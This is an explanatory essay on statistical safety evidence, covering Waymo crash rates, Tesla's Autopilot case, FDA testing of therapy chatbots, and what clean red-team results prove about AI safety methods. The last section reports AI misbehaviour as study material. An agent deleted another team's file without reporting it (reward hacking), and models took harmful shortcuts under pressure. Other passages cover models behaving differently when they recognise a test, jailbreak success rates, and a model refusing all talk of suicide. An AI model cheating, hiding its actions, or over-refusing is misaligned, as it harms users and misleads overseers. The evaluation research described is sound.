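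Waymo's total is just short of RAND's 275 million miles, but the zero-death formula no longer applies because its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned off the road to park, and the rider fell in front of another car and died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Leaving out this death because the Waymo may have done nothing wrong would bias the comparison, since the human benchmark includes blameless drivers too.

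After one death, the tester needs the average count m at which one death or none would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, so m ≈ 4.74

One death would replace the 3 in the rule of three with a larger number, raising the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Two deaths would raise it to about 578 million. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, they would have about an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance in about a year and a half. These figures use RAND's national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads and is only a rough guide to city streets. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven far enough.

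### Objections and outside checks

Waymo has an interest in the result of its own analysis. But federal rules require it to report its crashes, it publishes the data behind its figures, and its methods have been peer-reviewed.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal reports on driverless-car crashes from July 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo adds an estimate of the missing human crashes to the benchmark, whereas they removed the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported. On injury crashes the two methods agree closely:

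| | Waymo's analysis | Insurers' institute |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The institute's 81% comes from only 14 Waymo crashes, and its 95% interval runs from 68% to 89%. Teoh and colleagues found a 68% reduction in crashes of all kinds, but that figure depends heavily on their judgement of which crashes were too minor to count. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes and discarded 308. The difference from human drivers would disappear if they had wrongly discarded about 139 of those, or 45%. An error rate that high seems unlikely, even though the people reviewing the reports knew that every one concerned a driverless car. However, the mileage came from Waymo, and the companies had written the crash reports and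 blacked out parts of nearly all of them. The study is therefore a better check on Waymo's reasoning than on the raw data.

The choice of roads and cities affects how large the reduction is more than whether there is one. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is about 1.3 for the whole urban area, including Oakland. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in that fivefold gap. Much of the rest presumably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. This is reasonable, but it makes the company's 90% reduction in San Francisco depend on a model. Waymo's injury rate there was still about 76% below the institute's benchmark. Neither analysis covers freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

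The objection about unreported human crashes is easier to answer, because Waymo's overall reduction would still be about 74% even if the police had heard about every injury crash.

Critics also point out that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes the institute kept involved an empty car. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also down by 82%.

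Waymo's crash figures combine miles driven by successive versions of its software. More than half of the miles date from after September 2025, and the crash reduction was 82% both at the end of 2025 and six months later, so better results from older versions are not raising the average. But a good record cannot rule out a new fault in the next update. Waymo relies on tests before each release to catch such faults, and the crash figures do not include the results of those tests.

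The average human driver is also a low standard, since it includes drunk and distracted people and old cars. It is the right one for estimating how total injuries change when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a driverless service "safe". The insurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo that set a higher standard by using only recent car models, and it still found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

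None of this evidence applies to other robotaxi companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### School buses and construction zones

Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, argues that safety dashboards can serve as public relations by playing down unusual failures, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo has had several such failures.

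In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The next month, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and checked with a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus and nobody crashed.

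According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars had driven into freeway construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

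On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it paused freeway rides in its other markets. Its cars still drive on surface streets.

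### How a good average can hide an unacceptable failure

The freeway ban does not contradict the 82% reduction in injury crashes, which describes surface streets. Crash counts also leave out cars that drive through construction zones without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023. Another 20 crashes that injured road workers would have lowered the reduction only from 82% to 80%.

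A regulator has good reasons not to accept those 20 crashes in exchange for preventing hundreds elsewhere. Road workers would face a new danger while the benefit went mostly to other people. The fault would also recur, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake, as three of them did near Burlingame. And the DMV could stop only the freeway service, so it did not have to choose between the two groups.

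Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, said in July that people should judge these vehicles on millions of miles of data and not on "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. He is right about claims of overall safety, but a single incident can reveal a defect. The FDA likewise accepts isolated case reports as a reason to doubt a medical device. The November incidents followed a recall meant to fix the same fault, so they were evidence that the repair had not worked.

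The ban may make freeway travel more dangerous, because many people who would have taken a robotaxi will go in a car with a human driver instead. Nobody knows whether human drivers are more dangerous than robotaxis on freeways, since Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to publish a comparison.

Waymo can show that it has fixed this fault without driving hundreds of millions of miles, by deliberately sending cars into construction zones with a specialist behind the wheel. If the cars handled 300 varied zones without an error, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 1% per zone. For a large fleet that passes such zones every day, the DMV might reasonably ask for a lower limit and a longer test.

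### Tesla and the word "Autopilot"

The DMV also brought a case against Tesla over the names of its driver-assistance systems. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving can steer and brake, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. From May 2021 Tesla's marketing said the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

The California DMV filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023, and an administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025. In December 2025 the department adopted the judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name. SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After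 Administrative Case* reports that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided suspension. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla sued the DMV anyway on 13 February 2026. According to Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026), Tesla mainly argues that it tells buyers several times that the cars are not autonomous, and that the DMV never showed that the names had misled anyone. The repeated warnings give Tesla's case some support, but they are hard to reconcile with an advertisement that promised trips with "no action required". The suit appears to be undecided.

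Private lawsuits have gone better for Tesla so far. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The customers have asked the full court to reconsider. The dispute is about whether they may sue together, so it does not affect the DMV's finding.

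The DMV could decide the Tesla case without a crash rate because the cars could not do what the advertisement described, however safely they drove. But it had to prove its accusation at a hearing, and the decision came more than two years after the accusation. By contrast, the DMV restricted Waymo within a week of the November incidents, and the company then had to prove that its cars were fit to return.

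## Therapy chatbots: what evidence the FDA should ask for

Therapy chatbots are programs that hold conversations meant to relieve depression, anxiety or similar problems. Whether the FDA reviews one depends largely on how the company describes it, just as California acted against Tesla because of what the company said its cars could do.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device, as the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains. The FDA could regulate some low-risk devices but chooses not to, such as an app that gives diagnosed patients a coping "skill of the day". The agency calls this enforcement discretion.

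A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression needs the FDA's permission, while the same program sold as a companion for stressful days may not. The agency can judge what the maker intends from the product's design and distribution as well as its label. But it would have to investigate each product, and there are tens of thousands of mental health apps. Most are sold as wellness products without FDA review, though the FTC's substantiation rule still covers their advertising.

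Slingshot AI sells one such product, a chatbot called Ash. Thomas Hull, representing the company, told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that wellness chatbots can remain low-risk under existing rules, and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, argued at the same meeting that the two categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her argument is stronger for generative chatbots than for older apps, because a chatbot has to reply to whatever the user types, including that he wants to die, while a breathing exercise has the same content for every user.

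The FDA has not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app company, found none among the 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI devices as of 29 September 2026. The list does include six AI aids for diagnosing autism, according to *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (Moen, 2026), and the FDA's own briefing counts such aids as mental health devices. The agency's 2025 statement to its advisers that none of its authorised AI devices was for mental health was therefore too broad.

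### The hypothetical chatbot

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence to require for therapy chatbots. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the agency's hypothetical product, which a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy but is willing to try software. The patient uses it alone at home, and it imitates a conversation with a human therapist.

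The committee thought such a device could bring therapy to people sooner, especially in rural areas. It also said the chatbot could miss signs of self-harm, invent facts, give biased advice, expose private data or encourage overuse, and that its performance could decline over time. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, warned that language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A person with depression often holds bleak beliefs that a therapist should question, so a chatbot that agrees with those beliefs could do real damage.

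The committee's advice on trials, recorded in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), covered most parts of a fair test:

- **Control group:** something more demanding than a waiting list.
- **Participants:** few exclusions, so that they resemble real patients.
- **Endpoints:** daily functioning and patients' own reports as well as the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression score, and the rate at which the device misses safety problems.
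- **Sequence:** testing with clinicians' oversight first, and with more independence later.

The FDA's briefing describes blinding a trial with a sham app that matches the real one in everything except the therapy, so that both groups spend similar time on similar screens. This is harder with a chatbot than with a fixed program. A sham chatbot that holds a warm, attentive conversation may help people by itself, but if it doesn't, users may realise they have the sham. Their expectations could then bias the result, as they may have done in the MDMA trials.

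The FDA then asked about versions sold without a prescription. The committee would consider one for people already diagnosed with depression, but only if their depression was mild and the evidence was as strong as for supervised use. It saw much more risk in a chatbot that diagnosed and treated people by itself, because depression can have physical causes that a conversation may not reveal. It saw the most risk in a version covering several conditions. For patients aged 21 or under, the committee wanted large trials run by specialists and continuous oversight by clinicians.

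### What the Therabot trial could not separate

Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College told the committee about Therabot, a chatbot his team had tested in a randomised trial. The team first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but the models' replies were unsafe or ineffective. It then had experts write training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

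Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published the trial in 2025. They enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, average symptom scores changed as follows:

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
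| Fall after 4 weeks | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Fall after 8 weeks | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Therabot users also improved more on anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms. Cheng (2026) rates the evidence "Excellent" in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, a summary for doctors.

The waiting list accounts for improvement that would have happened anyway, but the remaining 3.5 points could have come from the therapy, the attention, a daily routine or the expectation of getting better. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hope could have affected their answers. Some people on the waiting list may also have put off seeking other help because they were due to receive the app, which would make Therabot look better than it is.

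Jacobson's staff also monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when they saw a risk. That was the right way to run the trial, but it means the results apply to a chatbot under human supervision. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. Even if none of the 106 users had come to serious harm, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious harm at about 2.8%.

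Other control groups would answer different questions:

| Control group | What a good result would show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Access to the chatbot is better than waiting for it | Whether the therapy or the attention helped |
| Sham chatbot | The therapeutic content helps | Whether users recognised the sham |
| General-purpose chatbot | The specialised product is better than one many people already use | Whether either is better than nothing |
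| Human therapist | The chatbot does about as well as a therapist | Whether both helped or neither did |

The FDA's hypothetical patient refuses to see a therapist, so comparing the chatbot with a human is less useful than comparing it with a sham or a general-purpose chatbot. Jacobson urged the agency not to require prescriptions, partly because so many people already use unregulated chatbots for support. That widespread use is also a good reason to include one of those chatbots in the next trial. A third group with no chatbot would show whether either one helps.

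### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

After the meeting, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all medical devices rather than issuing rules. The paper came out on 18 August 2026, with comments invited until 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses.

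The FDA proposes to rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, to telling the user what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a device that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would be rated less risky than one that starts emergency stroke treatment on its own. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its rating. The agency would also judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with information can drift into telling the patient what to do.

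These ideas suit therapy chatbots well, but they apply only to products that the FDA already treats as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency did not say which generative AI functions those are, or how much testing each level of risk would require. A company could therefore still avoid the scheme by labeling its chatbot a wellness product.

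The premarket evaluation borrows from the way doctors qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests, the equivalent of exams, on up to ten kinds of competence. For a therapy chatbot, the most important would be recognising an emergency, staying within its role during a long conversation and admitting uncertainty. Sending every sad user to hospital would count as a failure too. The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real use, by one or more of five methods:

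1. running the device on past patients' records
2. running it silently alongside normal care
3. testing it on actors who play patients
4. having clinicians judge its work on real cases
5. running a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

The FDA says it might not need a prospective study in every case.

The comparison with doctors has a weakness that Becker had described to the committee. Language models outperform physicians on licensing exams, yet they can answer an impossible question with high confidence. A doctor's exam score is evidence of wider ability because people who pass also tend to have ordinary judgement and years of supervised practice. Nobody can assume that of a chatbot, so its exam has to test directly for failures that examiners would never expect in a doctor. Another problem, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is that the FDA does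 not explain how anyone would set the pass mark.

### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it closely after sale. Innolitics, a consultancy that takes AI devices through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a premarket study can bankrupt a small company and tests one version of the device on one group of people, months before launch, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

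Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, had taken the opposite view at the November meeting. He said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later, and that a company might use its authorisation to defend itself against people its chatbot had harmed. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that keep changing.

Innolitics is right about rare failures and new versions, which no trial of a few hundred people can cover. But monitoring without a control group cannot show whether the therapy works. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks, more than half the improvement among Therabot users. A company that monitored a useless chatbot could report a similar improvement among its users. The FDA could reasonably accept more uncertainty about rare harms in low-risk patients, but it should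 require a randomised comparison before it concludes that a chatbot treats depression.

### Limbic's chatbot, on sale before authorisation

The FDA is already trying out a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies offer unauthorised devices to patients in a new Medicare payment scheme (Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65). FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires clinicians to supervise treatment, and the agency expects companies to collect data and later apply for authorisation. To enter, a company needs evidence that its device is adequately safe and a "reasonable expectation" that it could benefit patients. The second requirement is weaker than the "reasonable assurance" of effectiveness that device makers normally have to provide.

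FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) doubts that the FDA can legally exempt devices in the pilot while similar ones outside it still need permission.

In August 2026 Limbic announced that an AI voice agent called Unpacked would offer CBT by telephone to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. Licensed clinicians review the sessions and can take over. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). The exclusions protect patients, but the pilot will therefore produce little evidence about the people the advisory committee worried about most.

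Limbic had better evidence than most companies. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood each had one session with a licensed therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's software, which checks both the user's messages and the model's replies. 22 clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which of the three had conducted each session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models. It also scored higher than the human therapists.

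The blinding makes this strong evidence that Limbic's software can conduct a session that experts consider good. But a skill rating is a surrogate endpoint, and a single session cannot show whether patients recover. The volunteers rated the AI and human therapists about equally, as Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports.

The company also reports recovery rates from everyday use: 51.7% among users with the most exposure to its software and 32.8% among those with less. Users were not randomly assigned to more or less exposure, and people who are getting better may keep using the software longer.

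Limbic's figures also leave out the number that the committee specifically wanted, the rate of missed emergencies. The company gives its detector of suicidal or abusive risk an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines recall (R), the share of risky messages that the detector catches, with precision (P), the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

With the published score of 0.69, the detector could be missing anywhere from none to nearly half of the risky messages. It would miss none if about 53% of its alarms were correct, and about 47% if all of them were. The FDA should therefore ask for recall, the share of risky messages caught, as a separate figure. Supervising clinicians may catch some of what the detector misses, so the FDA should ask for recall both with and without their help.

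### Testing a product that keeps changing

Unlike a pill, a therapy chatbot may change after approval. Many companies build theirs on a language model from another firm, which can update or withdraw the model at any time. The company may also change the chatbot's instructions, filters or sources.

The FDA already has one tool for this, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes its future changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and can then make them without a new application. In the discussion paper, the agency suggests that a changed device could retake the benchmarks it passed before sale. This would work for fixed tests, such as whether a detector flags a given message, but it works less well for therapy, because a new model's reply changes what the patient says next. Testers therefore can't replay an old conversation and need new ones with actors, simulated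 patients or real people.

Limbic tried its software with four different underlying models. The models varied in quality on their own but performed similarly inside the software. This suggests that Limbic could switch among those four without much change in performance, but it does not show that a future model would perform similarly.

Advisers and speakers at the November meeting disagreed about who should do the retesting. Jacobson thought developers should do it while the FDA audited their process. Two researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted companies to give outsiders access so they could simulate crises and test the replies. The FDA is now considering independent testers for parts of the work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Outside testing matters more here than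 for drugs because a company could otherwise tune each new version to pass its own benchmark. Such tuning becomes much harder if the testers keep some of their simulated patients secret.

Abrams wanted companies to address such changes before authorisation as well. For example, they could test several successive versions during the trial period. If small updates caused large swings in the rate of missed emergencies, the FDA would have a good reason to require a full retest after every update.

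### Professional bodies and the states

The American Psychological Association has not opposed therapy chatbots outright. Its representative, Vaile Wright, told the committee that many people cannot get care, even with telehealth, but described consumer chatbots as inconsistent in quality, unclear in purpose and largely unregulated. The association wants stronger evidence both before and after products go on sale, and a public list of authorised products so that patients and therapists can tell them from wellness apps. Such a list would cost little and make it harder to pass off a therapy product as a wellness app, though it would currently include no generative chatbots.

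The American Psychiatric Association was more sceptical. Speaking for it, Brooke Trainum said no high-quality evidence showed that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Jacobson presented a randomised trial at the same meeting, but Trainum's claim is defensible if "high-quality" evidence requires a control group that can separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of receiving attention. In April 2026, the American Medical Association asked Congress to act (Bossetta, 2026, *AMA Says Congress Must Act To Ensure Safety Of AI Chatbots*).

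Some states had already set rules for AI in mental health care in 2025. Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI but let licensed therapists use AI for supporting tasks such as administration. Nevada barred companies from presenting AI as capable of providing mental health care. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are AI, and restricted what companies may do with users' data.

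The Illinois ban applies no matter how well a chatbot does in trials. It protects people from untested therapy, but it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It may therefore restrict companies most when they are willing to call their product a treatment and test it as one. Utah's rule that users must be told they are talking to a machine avoids that problem, but users still don't learn whether the chatbot helps.

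These state laws may not last, because in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override much of the states' regulation of AI (National Law Review, *Today's Goldilocks Problem*, 2026). If Congress does so before the FDA decides which chatbots count as devices, a chatbot sold for "wellness" could escape both state rules and federal review.

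## Red-team tests: what a clean result proves about an AI safety method

Many therapy chatbots run on a general-purpose language model that its developer has already tested for harmful answers. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. Typically, a developer applies a new safety method to a model, sends it 520 harmful requests (the number in the AdvBench test set) and reports that the model refused them all.

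That result directly shows only that the model refused those 520 requests on that occasion. By the rule of three, it also puts an upper limit of about 0.57% on the failure rate for similar requests. Developers usually want to claim more, for example that the method made the model safer or that the model is safe to release.

Testing whether the method helped requires giving the same requests to the same model without it, since that model might also have refused all 520. Suppose the untreated model fails on five requests and the treated model on none. If the method had no effect, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either version, so the chance of all five occurring in the untreated model would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. With four failures, the chance would be 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A clean result is therefore decent evidence for the method only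 if the untreated model fails at least five times.

The developer also has to run both versions again. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so if the developer picks requests because the untreated model once failed on them, some of the improvement would have happened even without the treatment.

Modest improvements take much larger tests to detect. Kaur calculates that if a method cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, comparing the two versions on 520 requests has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 requests for each version.

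### Weighing a clean sheet against one failure

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to work out how far a result should change someone's mind about a model. It compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the model is risky) ÷ P(result if the model is acceptable)

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence. A ratio below 1 favours the acceptable model, and one above 1 favours the risky one. Multiplying the odds someone gave before the test that the model is risky rather than acceptable by the ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards.

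Suppose a risky model fails on 1 request in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. The risky model would pass all 520 requests with probability 0.999^520 = 0.594, and the acceptable one with probability 0.9995^520 = 0.771. So the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is

0.594 ÷ 0.771 = 0.77

Someone who started with even odds that the model is the risky one would now put the chance at 44% (odds of 0.77 to 1), a drop of only six percentage points.

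If the model fails exactly once, the probabilities are 0.309 for the risky model and 0.201 for the acceptable one. The ratio is 1.54, and the chance that the model is risky rises from 50% to 61%. One failure therefore counts for more than a clean sheet at this failure rate, but not at every rate. In each row below, the acceptable model fails half as often as the risky one:

| Failure rate of the risky model | Chance the model is risky after no failures | After one failure |
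|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.2% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

Once the rate exceeds about 0.133%, a clean result shifts the odds more than a single failure does. Kaur cites this against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. At a rate of 1%, a clean result is, by this measure, 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure.

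That comparison is easy to misread, because a single failure also favours the acceptable model when the model it is compared with has a failure rate above about 0.267%. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 requests, so a single failure is evidence against that rate. A single failure counts against the acceptable model only when the other model's rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%, and in that narrow range a clean result is stronger evidence than the failure.

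To make the odds ten times more favourable, a developer needs 458 clean requests if the risky rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. Such sets can provide good evidence about fairly common failures, but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can give the harmful answer, a possibility that a clean result can't rule out. One such failure refutes the claim that a method blocks every request of that kind, just as one missed knife refuted Evolv's claim to detect all weapons.

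### What the calculation assumes

The 0.77 ratio depends on comparing two fairly similar models. Even if the alternative were a model that never fails, the ratio would fall only to 0.59, and the chance that the tested model is risky would still be 37%.

The calculation, like the rule of three, assumes that requests are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many of them from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar requests and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

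Developers rarely publish enough for readers to make this correction. For its Claude 2 model in 2023, Anthropic reported harmful results on four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which matters more to users than the number of prompts. Kaur found only one result in nine such documents from several developers that included exact counts of both failures and tests.

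### A benchmark is a surrogate endpoint

Even a test with no failures on 100,000 requests would show only how the model behaves on the benchmark, not what happens after release. The benchmark score is therefore a surrogate endpoint. As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, Kaur counts a good score only if it predicts less harm among the people who will use the model. Without that link, a model could refuse every request on the benchmark and still fail on most of what users send it.

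Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. On one measure, the benchmark requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and about 0.06 to the real questions. Most people are not trying to cause harm, so harmful requests ought to differ from ordinary ones, and the gap is limited evidence against the benchmarks. Requests from people who do intend harm would be a better comparison, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

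To validate a benchmark, researchers would need scores for many models and the rate at which each model causes real harm, but data on those rates barely exist. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) clearly acted against their users' intentions. These cases show that the problem is real, but researchers can't calculate rates from them without knowing how many tasks each model carried out.

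Results can differ greatly even between artificial settings. Sehwag and Siegel (2025), in *Crumbling Under Pressure*, describe a test in which the safe way to do a task kept failing while a harmful shortcut worked. On average, models took the harmful option 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate without pressure, 2.2%, but reached 10.5% under the most pressure, even when the dangerous tool was plainly labelled.

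A test can also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic admits in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests someone built. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of a model that refuses every conversation about suicide. Such a model would do well on a test that counts refusals but fail people in crisis. Anthropic recommends also counting how often a model refuses harmless requests, and testing long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

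Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it was "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings tested, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Models that recognise a test and behave differently add to the difficulty. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, both said the tests did not accurately reflect behaviour in commercial products. Mallen still thinks evaluations can be very meaningful, and he sees strong evidence from them that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

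### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks

Kaur wants AI testing to follow medicine, which responded to disasters such as thalidomide by moving to larger trials with plans registered in advance. The comparison works well for accidents, such as a model giving the wrong dose to someone who asks in good faith. These users aren't trying to make the model fail, so a large random sample of their questions would give a good estimate of the failure rate in real use.

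Deliberate misuse is different because people who want harmful help can see what the model refuses, change their request and try again. They can also tell others what worked. The failure rate of a model under attack therefore depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers are, whereas a drug that harms one patient in 1,000 in a trial will harm roughly the same share of similar patients later.

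In a public competition in November 2026, the success rate per message was much lower than the success rate per person. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a site where the security startup Gray Swan publishes its tests of AI models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to make models misbehave. Only 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but 26% of the people succeeded at least once, and those who did averaged about 133 successes each. A developer who reported only the 2.8% would greatly understate the chance that a motivated person succeeds.

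Published defences have often done worse in outsiders' retests than in their developers' own tests. This is more likely when the developers' tests use a fixed list of requests, because they can tune the method to that list.

Kaur's approach can handle testers who adapt. If an expert chooses each request based on the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred requests. Suppose such a campaign would break 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11, which is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark requests in the 1-in-1,000 example. But if the campaign would break 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.15 = 0.67, and the failed attempt is weak evidence of safety.

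Those percentages are invented for illustration. To estimate the first, testers have to run the same campaign on a model they know is unsafe, just as a scanner's testers have to carry real knives through it. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers break them. The second percentage is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough.

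Testers also need enough time, because people who misuse a model after release have no deadline. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary.

### What Gray Swan's common test adds

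Developers' own results are hard to compare because each company chooses its own requests, scoring and settings. The startup Gray Swan launched a tracker on 1 December 2026 that applies 17 benchmarks to models from many companies. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated:

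| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
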